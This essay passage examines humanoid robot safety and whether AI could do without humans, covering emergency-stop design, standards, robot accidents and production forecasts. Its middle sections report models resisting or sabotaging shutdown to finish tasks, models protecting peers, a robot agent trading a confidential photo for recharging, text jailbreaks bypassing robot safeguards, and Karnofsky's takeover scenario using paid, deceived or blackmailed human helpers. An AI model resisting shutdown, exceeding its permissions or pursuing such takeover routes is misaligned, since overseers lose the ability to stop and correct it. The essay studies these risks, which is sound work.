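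- Neura Robotics, a German company, makes an 80-kilogram humanoid that tries to recover its balance when a joint fails. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition, its founder told Mint.
- Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot on wheels, with the battery low in the base. Its co-founder says it will not fall.

Prather and Keller suggest that when someone comes near, a robot could plant both feet and position itself so that if it fell, it would fall away from that person. They also mention airbags, soft contact points and overhead gantries for dangerous areas.

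To stop gently, a robot without wheels needs some of its software to keep working after someone presses the stop button, so the safeguard is no longer fully separate from the machine it guards. The robot must sense, predict and plan to keep or regain its balance, and the result depends on the floor, the load and how hard something has pushed it. Engineers can't easily rate this in failures per hour, as they would a relay, and Prather and Keller found no standard test for it.

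The three control layers in Figure's robots suggest a compromise. An emergency stop could disconnect System 2, which interprets requests and is the only layer likely to hold a goal, and System 1, which steers the hands. System 0, which only handles balance, would then lower the robot to the floor. People would still have to trust System 0, a trained network that nobody can check line by line, but they could test it thoroughly on this one narrow job.

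Nvidia, which makes chips for robots, has instead developed a safety system that interprets sensor data and decides whether conditions allow the robot to carry on. Amit Goel, who directs its robotics work, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This design should reduce needless stops. But each extra connection makes it harder to prove that a fault in the main software, or a capable model running there, can't affect the safety system.

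Stopping halfway through a job can be dangerous, even for a robot that never falls. A robot lifting someone out of the bath should not freeze or sit down. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers decide in advance how a robot should leave each task, test this by withdrawing permission at random moments, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Ordinary safety functions detect hazards, so they wouldn't stop a robot that was safely doing something its owner had forbidden.

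### Standards that leave out the home

No published safety standard covers two-legged robots properly. The existing ones assume a base that stays upright without power. The standard for personal care robots calls for makers to minimise the risk of overturning, but refers them to wheelchair standards for stability tests. Prather and Keller conclude that each manufacturer has to prove on its own that its robots are safe enough.

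The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. The committee had a draft under review by June 2026, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. The standard's writers want to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, because detailed rules could soon be out of date.

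ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out. It does not cover homes or robots whose movements a remote operator fully controls. A company could therefore meet the standard without having shown that its robot is safe around children.

European law goes further. The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess six kinds of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. Two of them involve machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that performs safety functions. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and machines that reach the market before then fall under the 2006 directive.

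The rule targets the right weakness, since a maker could otherwise certify its own learned safeguard. But it applies only when the safety function itself uses learning, so a robot with a large foundation model planning its day could fall outside the rule if its emergency stop is a conventional circuit. The rule is less clear about a balance controller that learned in simulation and no longer changes. Whether the two categories cover it may depend on whether balancing counts as a safety function, as Prather and Keller argue it does for a biped, and on what "self-evolving" means.

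### Mishaps without resistance

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a humanoid kicking a small boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. It was performing a programmed martial-arts routine when the boy leaned in and its spinning kick caught him. He doubled up in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) adds that engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

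They may well have been right. The robot carried out its routine, which did not allow for a child. Speed and separation monitoring or a rope around the stage could have prevented the kick. ISO's standard would not have applied even if it had been in force, because an amusement park admits the public.

Lim mentions two similar accidents. A G1 hit a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March, and a robot at a sports event left its track and ran into a spectator. Mint reported on a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. But the makers have an interest in saying so, and few humanoids have yet worked close to people for long.

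None of these incidents is resistance. A robot resists if it detects that someone is trying to stop it and acts to prevent that. The kick and the flailing arm involved no such attempt, and a robot that wanders off its track has lost its way. Such malfunctions are the more immediate danger, which better sensors and barriers should reduce. They are not evidence for or against Warwick's fear that machines will refuse to be switched off.

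### A robot dog and a red button

The closest thing to evidence of resistance in a robot comes from *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* by Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade put a language model in charge of a robot dog and instructed the model to patrol a room. The model received input from the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

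In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 trials in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. It interfered less often when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, but it still did so occasionally in simulation.

Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate. A true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent would fit the physical result, so the two figures are compatible. The physical trials are more useful as proof that a robot can resist being shut down. The model detected a hand on a real button, linked it to the end of its patrol and acted to prevent it. It therefore met most of the conditions in the coffee argument, which holds that a machine with a job has a reason to stay on until the job is done.

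The model could interfere because the button worked through software the model could access. It did not need to use the dog's body, and a humanoid's arms would have helped little. The model could not have interfered with an ordinary factory emergency stop, which is wired to cut the motors directly.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

Palisade had first found the behaviour in models without bodies. In the basic test, a model solves a few maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it is told that its next request will shut down the machine it is running on. It can make the request and leave the task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown.

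*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. Their behaviour varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions, but some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

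Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for robot makers, who would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt rather than expect every owner to repeat it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models might simply be confused about which instruction came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions:

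| Situation | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the first row, the researchers counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only looked around the computer or tried to hand in its answers early, so the other 93 per cent of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied with the clearer instructions in all 500 runs.

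Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. When Gemini had been warned and still did not comply, its reasoning cited the need to complete the main task or at least save its progress. It also often raised the possibility of a trick. In 89 per cent of those cases, it considered whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the test is evidence that accidents could happen, but only weak evidence that models value their own survival.

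A small replication had a similar result. In a one-week project for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant found that o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs that used Palisade's wording and in none that used wording based on Google DeepMind's.

A Palisade author replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. They reported that telling models that shutdown takes precedence had not stopped every model they tried from resisting. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own, which it took as further evidence that wording matters. The Palisade author added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so neither side yet knows why models resist in some circumstances and not others.

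The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both think the models interfered mainly to get the job done. The coffee argument predicts this, though here the job was solving maths problems. The last row of the table also fits the argument, because once the models had finished the job, they had no reason to stay on and didn't try to. For someone trying to switch off a robot, it hardly matters whether the robot blocks the switch to save itself or to finish its task.

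People still disagree about how reassuring the clear instructions are. They show that something can outweigh a model's task, the condition sceptics of the coffee argument care about most. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might discover, and that training on longer tasks will strengthen the reasoning behind those shortcuts. A co-author replied that the models had shown only a narrow tendency to protect a particular task, not a general one to preserve themselves. The commenter saw no real difference, since being switched off would interfere with nearly any task.

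The commenter has a point about the reasoning, but the experiments can't show whether it will get stronger. The models named here date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse. Even with perfect compliance in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb. If a million household robots each received a stop order, up to 3,000 might not comply. The actual number might be zero, but a test of this size can't establish that.

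In a University of California study described by Fortune (2026), models also acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers call this "peer preservation" and suggest that models may have picked up a human pattern of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a problem for the old proposal by Warwick's critics Medvedev and Aldasheva that people could use loyal machines to put down disloyal ones.

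### Passing the butter

Other tests of language models in robot bodies have mostly found incompetence. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Andon Labs, tested how well six models could deliver butter with a small wheeled robot. The robot had no arms, so the study measured only the planning and judgement that a humanoid's top layer of control would supply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks. People who steered the same robot remotely completed 95 per cent, although nobody had shown them the building first.

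Some of the worst results came from tasks that involved other people. In one, the robot had to wait until the customer confirmed that he had taken the butter. The models did this in 10 per cent of trials and the human operators in 67 per cent. Grok 4 announced its arrival and left for the charging dock six seconds later. No model succeeded at another task, in which the robot had to notice that the customer had moved from the place marked on the map and ask where he was.

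These models usually didn't wait for an answer, and people have the final say only if the robot waits to hear it. Leaving after six seconds is not resistance, but a household robot with the same fault might ask whether to throw out a box of letters and start before anyone could answer.

The models also had trouble accounting for the robot's body. One sent the robot down a flight of stairs because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. After the researchers explained this, the model avoided stairs, but it once drove the robot over the edge of some while moving closer to photograph them as a warning.

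Finally, Sharrock and colleagues tested what a model would do to recharge. They let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to repair it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, while GPT-5 was more careful. Claude may have broken a rule to stay switched on, but the researchers point out that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. Its description of the screen mentioned only what looked like an email inbox. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to make the same request of a fully charged robot.

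### A stop outside the model's reach

These results make it risky to rely on a model's own judgement or goodwill. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used only text to get a range of AI-controlled robots to bypass their safeguards. Software agents without bodies also exceeded the authority people had given them in several incidents in 2026.

Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that robots need "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right". He proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. He says a list of forbidden movements would not be enough, because the safety of a movement depends on its surroundings. A robot tilts a kettle in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He also doesn't trust current models to judge such situations in real time.

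If the red button had cut the robot dog's motors through its own circuit, the dog would have stopped even if the model resisted the shutdown. Engineers could have made the robot safe without first working out whether the resistance came from a survival drive or a muddled instruction. This kind of brake also works on a robot that someone has tricked or that has misread a flight of stairs.

The no-entry zones are harder to apply. A robot that washes an old man or helps him out of bed has to touch him, so its zone would need exceptions and a way to decide when they apply. The robot also has to recognise people before it can keep away from them, which now usually takes machine learning. The safety layer would then still depend on an AI recognising people correctly. But that AI could be a small system with a single job that takes no spoken or written orders, so nobody could use instructions to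 get around it.

Even a perfectly reliable emergency stop is useless if nobody can reach it. A humanoid could stand in front of a stop button on the wall or take a remote control out of someone's hand, whereas a wheeled robot with no arms could do much less to interfere. Several separate stops would help, including one outside the house. Agility Robotics says its Digit robot already has a safety-rated channel for emergency-stop signals. A remote stop has to work even if the main software is faulty or hostile, and the simplest way to ensure this is for the robot to stop whenever the signal disappears. But the robot would then also stop whenever the connection failed, perhaps halfway up the stairs with an old man holding its arm.

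Stopping a robot also halts only its body. If the model runs on a distant computer, it can keep running there, and if a million robots share the same software, stopping one leaves the rest moving. Switching the robot back on restores whatever made it misbehave, unless someone has found the cause. A person also has to decide to press the button, and a model that can't touch the circuit might still persuade the old man that everything is fine, or behave well while anyone is watching.

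## Could machines with robot bodies do without humans?

If every household robot in a country ignored its off switch on the same night, and none of the emergency brakes worked, the robots would still need to recharge within hours. People run the power stations, repair the cables, and make the spare motors and the chips that run the robots' software. Robots that killed or drove out these people would soon stop working. The robots in *R.U.R.* discover that they need people only after they have won, and Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on them.

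An AI without a body has the same problem. It may be able to copy itself to another computer, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer. If it got rid of people, it would have no one to maintain the equipment it depends on. With enough robot bodies, machines could do the work they now need people for.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, imagines that every human suddenly dies. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories, mines and robots it already had.

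The machines would need constant maintenance just to keep running, because buildings leak, cables corrode and chips fail. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection against solar storms and the heat and pollution of their own industry. Cotra expects this to require scientific discoveries well beyond what people know today.

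Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends both on how capable the AI is and on what people have built and handed over to it. An AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient if human crews still do the repairs. Cotra thinks the gap between what AI could do and what it actually does would close quickly, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

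Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines would probably keep going for centuries. This is her personal judgement, and she knows many people will find it absurd. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do nearly everything, people do the few remaining tasks, and nobody can tell whether the machines could manage without them.

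### Repairs, mines and unwritten knowledge

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this will take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk magazine, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

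Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs and human help used up much of the profit. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will need years to expand the service. Lee therefore expects ten to twenty years to pass between the first humanoid with human abilities and the hundred-millionth cheap, repairable one.

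Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoids back. Cotra suspects that it is mostly their software, as it was with self-driving cars, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee points to their hands and to wear. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. There is some evidence for both views. Language models have become much better at programming robots in a short time, but Musk admits that Optimus still wears out too quickly.

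Lee's most interesting argument is about tacit knowledge, the things workers know that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from going wrong. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers have knowledge of this kind. If AI systems lacked it, even a billion strong and nimble robots could not run a chip factory.

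Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI systems to do those jobs before any such disaster, because doing so would be profitable. She says orders from AI companies are already straining the leading chipmaker, which isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, adds that America lacks trained staff. Cotra also expects AI systems to become good at learning new work by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Her answer is strong for chip factories, where a lot of money depends on automation, but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers, which have less reason to train an AI. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots learning many physical jobs at once, much as language models learned to write both essays and computer code.

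Supply chains also spread the remaining human work around the world. If a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the last 1 per cent, and the same goes for forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under houses. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's directions, might be enough to keep an AI population going. He thought it would take more like tens of millions.

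Cotra mentions that very intelligent systems might avoid many of these problems by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. They would then not need millions of humanoids. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. No existing technology comes close enough to test either view.

### Taking over with human hands

Even if an AI has to keep people alive, it doesn't have to obey them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could take over if they turned against people, leaving aside why they would. He thinks they could do so even if none had a body and each was no smarter than a capable person.

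His argument rests on numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can then run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ calculations a second for each running copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. He estimates that this would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each did the work of a well-paid programmer, scientist or trader, together they could earn enough to rent more computers and run more copies.

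Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could get people to do physical work by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising to treat them well after the takeover. Human allies could rent land and buildings in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to notice that an AI was using the property. The AI systems could also operate existing robots and military drones remotely. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

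Karnofsky answers two common objections. He argues that AI systems could secure their computers out of people's reach before anyone unplugged them, and that rival companies' systems would not keep one another in check if they cooperated against people. The claim about cooperation is the weakest part of his case, because a very large number of systems, many of them under observation, would have to cooperate without a leak that stopped the plan. The human helpers are more plausible, because a paid technician may never learn who sent a work order.

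Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control while they still depended on people. They would need to be self-sufficient only to wipe people out and survive. But the amount of human help they need still matters. AI systems that relied on tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to keep those workers fed and reasonably cooperative, and the workers could strike or sabotage the machines. Cotra points out that once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

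### The industrial explosion

How soon machines could have enough bodies to do without humans depends on how fast robots can build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought calls the note rough and expects the loop to start only after AI has automated most mental work. Developers can make millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but building millions of humanoids would take years, even with a perfect design.

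The note divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems give them advice as they work and reorganise whole firms. Forethought guesses that individual workers would become about twice as productive and better-run firms would add a factor of three. Office workers who moved into manual jobs would add another factor of two. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output.
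2. Robots replace the human workers. No single robot has to build a copy of itself. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole reproduces, much as Butler described in *Erewhon*. Many of the robots might be humanoid at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later designs would probably drop the human shape.
3. Very small machines take over production. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do. Forethought takes its speed limit from animals with brains, since the machines would need fairly complex behaviour. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

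The last stage is the most speculative, because fruit flies are small and reproduce quickly, but that doesn't show anyone can build a machine that does the same and also makes tractors. The second stage, for which Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year, matters most for self-sufficiency.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. One estimate asks how quickly factories could produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers used about 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital and produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value. (The note prints billions by mistake, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

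5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If all that output went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought recognises that this estimate leaves out labour costs and the time it takes to build a complex factory. But automated factories could run day and night, and it thinks very capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

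The other estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. Forethought imagines a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive in each of them, so its work is worth 240,000 dollars a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars to make:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the factory's owner might recover that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the cost of new factories would have to be covered in one year, at ten times the usual annual amount. Rushed construction also costs more. These problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years.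 It then allows for AI replacing the designers and managers whose pay may make up half of a robot's cost, which brings the estimate back down to about a year or less.

The note's main text puts the doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years" for the real world. For comparison, it reports that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots of all kinds took six years, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time.

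A later calculation by Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids some of the guesswork by using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more steel, electricity and machinery. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips and calculates that, if the whole system reinvested everything it produced, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

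Binder explains that economies grow much more slowly now because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

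The estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that AI-controlled machines can do whatever human workers do. Binder defends this assumption by noting that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and that some amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. These are good reasons to think that robots don't need perfect hands. But they don't answer Lee's argument about knowledge, because Binder's tables of what a chip factory buys leave out what its workers know.

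### What factories can build now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, approached the question from existing factories. Their study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that annual robot production takes about three years to double on average across five types of robot. The types differ greatly:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
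|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Parts would limit a sudden expansion of humanoid production. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The typical humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million of these a year:

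3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Another type of reducer, common in elbows, also limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Even this figure assumes that every suitable reducer goes into a humanoid. At that rate, building a billion humanoids would take 2,000 years.

The limit will rise, because makers of reducers need neither the extreme precision nor the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual jobs and demand exploded at the end of 2027, using wartime production as a comparison. In the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and a synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

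They conclude that humanoid makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Five to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

These results don't refute Forethought, because Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots. Their figures describe the years before that could begin. The results do show that anyone who expects a one-year doubling time has to explain how robots would become capable and numerous enough to start building more robots.

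### How long to a billion?

On 1 September 2026 Musk told a G20 meeting on innovation that there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years, each perhaps five times as productive as a person. He called this "a conservative estimate", according to International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World*. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts about a billion by 2050.

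Suppose there are 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026. The number of doublings it takes to reach a billion is:

log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

Multiplying 13.3 by the doubling time gives the length of the wait.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to a billion humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Epoch AI's average for yearly production of all robots | 40 years |
| 22 months | Needed for Morgan Stanley's forecast | 24 years |
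| 1 year | Forethought's estimate for robots that build robots | 13 years |
| 9 months | Needed for Musk's forecast | 10 years |
| 6 months | Recent growth in yearly humanoid production | Under 7 years |

The table shows the number of robots in existence, while Epoch AI measured yearly production. If production keeps doubling at a steady rate, the total eventually doubles at the same rate as long as the robots last, but grows more slowly if they wear out. If each humanoid lasted five years, the world would have to make 200 million a year just to keep a billion in use.

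The doubling time could also shrink as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, starting from a one-year doubling time, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would reach a billion in under six years. This calculation is hypothetical, and no industry has sustained such acceleration for long.

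### The starting figure

The figure of 100,000 is a rounded guess. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids for 2025, with only a few thousand before that, gives about 20,000 by the end of that year. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports a forecast of over 50,000 for the whole year, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports one of around 60,000. Adding these forecasts to the earlier 20,000 gives a total of 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2026.

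*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments for the first half of 2026 at almost twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world. If the report is right, the total would pass 100,000. The exact number matters little, because starting with half or twice as many robots changes the number of doublings needed by only one.

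The definition of a robot makes a bigger difference. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* (2026) compares Musk's figure of a billion robots with the 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Growing from 4.66 million to a billion would take only 7.7 doublings, or 23 years if each doubling takes three years. But most of those industrial robots are arms on fixed stands, and Musk was talking about humanoids.

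### Why recent growth may not last

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the world would have a billion humanoids even sooner than Musk predicts. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it started from almost nothing. A company can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand with one new workshop, but going from 500,000 to a million takes large factories and far more parts.

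The current mix of customers is another reason for doubt. More than 60 per cent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures in 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve or guide the public in places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the trial stage. Demand from such places is limited, so to keep doubling shipments, makers will need customers who buy robots because they do a job well and cheaply.

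Forecasters have recently been too cautious, however. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). The research firm IDC raised its world forecast for 2030 by half, to 750,000 a year (Yeniçağ, 2026, *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*). IDC also found that the average cost of a humanoid had fallen from $37,000 to $29,600. Falling prices could attract the practical customers the industry needs, if the robots are good enough.

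### Musk's path and Morgan Stanley's

Musk's forecast requires the number of humanoids to grow about 2.5-fold every year. That would mean 4 million by the end of 2030, about 2.4 million of them made that year. Denain and Rivière think factories could manage this if demand takes off by the end of 2027. The later years would be much harder, since the world would have to make about 600 million humanoids in the final year alone.

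Tesla's plans fall far short of that number. *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company wants to make about 10 million robots a year in Austin, on top of the million planned for Fremont. At full capacity, the two sites would need about 91 years to make a billion. Musk warned that Optimus would be harder to mass-produce than anything Tesla had made, because "everything on the robot is new".

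Musk expects robots to close the gap by building more robots, so his forecast amounts to predicting an industrial explosion. That explosion would have to start almost at once and average a faster pace than Forethought's initial one. His record doesn't inspire confidence. Tesla missed its 2025 date for putting Optimus to work in its own factories, and OKDIARIO notes that it was still installing its first production lines in July 2026. He has also changed his mind about when there will be a billion robots. Torque News' *A Billion Tesla Humanoid Robots In the 2040s, Says Elon Musk* reports that he once agreed with a forecast for the 2040s.

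Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050 doesn't require an industrial explosion. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) projects 13 million in use by 2035. To get there from 100,000 at the end of 2026, the number would have to double about every 15 months. After that, doubling every 29 months would be enough to reach a billion by 2050. Most of the robots would arrive in the last few doublings, which is why Morgan Stanley can describe adoption as slow until the mid-2030s.

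Even this may be too fast. The research firm Omdia expects makers to ship 2.6 million humanoids in 2035, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2035年人形機器人 年出貨量增至260萬台*. Musk's path would require about 240 million that year. The gap reflects a disagreement about whether robots will soon be able to do most physical work, including making robots. It is too large to come from different ways of counting.

### Many robots, but not independent

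A billion humanoids could still depend on people. Omdia estimates that each one contains more than 50 chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors for robots and similar machines. If TSMC's human engineers stopped working, the supply of new robots would soon run out, however many were already at work. Morgan Stanley, which forecasts a billion humanoids, expects about 90 per cent of them to do simple, repetitive work in structured settings, which is much easier than repairing the equipment in a chip factory.

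Binder argues that a few jobs that robots can't do would hardly slow an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it depends on people being there to do the twentieth task, and an economy that was 95 per cent automated could still stop if everyone died.

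Lee expects many firms to stop at roughly that point because it will be cheaper. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job, and a person can bring it parts and fix it when it jams. He would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. He would worry more if humanoids took over a growing share of whole jobs. Cotra is less concerned with the robots' shape, since specialised machines could also remove people from the process one task at a time.

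Machines might also become independent with far fewer than a billion robots. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's equipment with bigger knobs. Solar panels last for decades and warehouses hold plenty of spare parts, so if people disappeared, a smaller number of robots might survive at first on what was left behind while they learned to make everything else they needed. They would have to restart chip production before the old chips wore out, which would probably be the hardest part if Lee is right about tacit knowledge.

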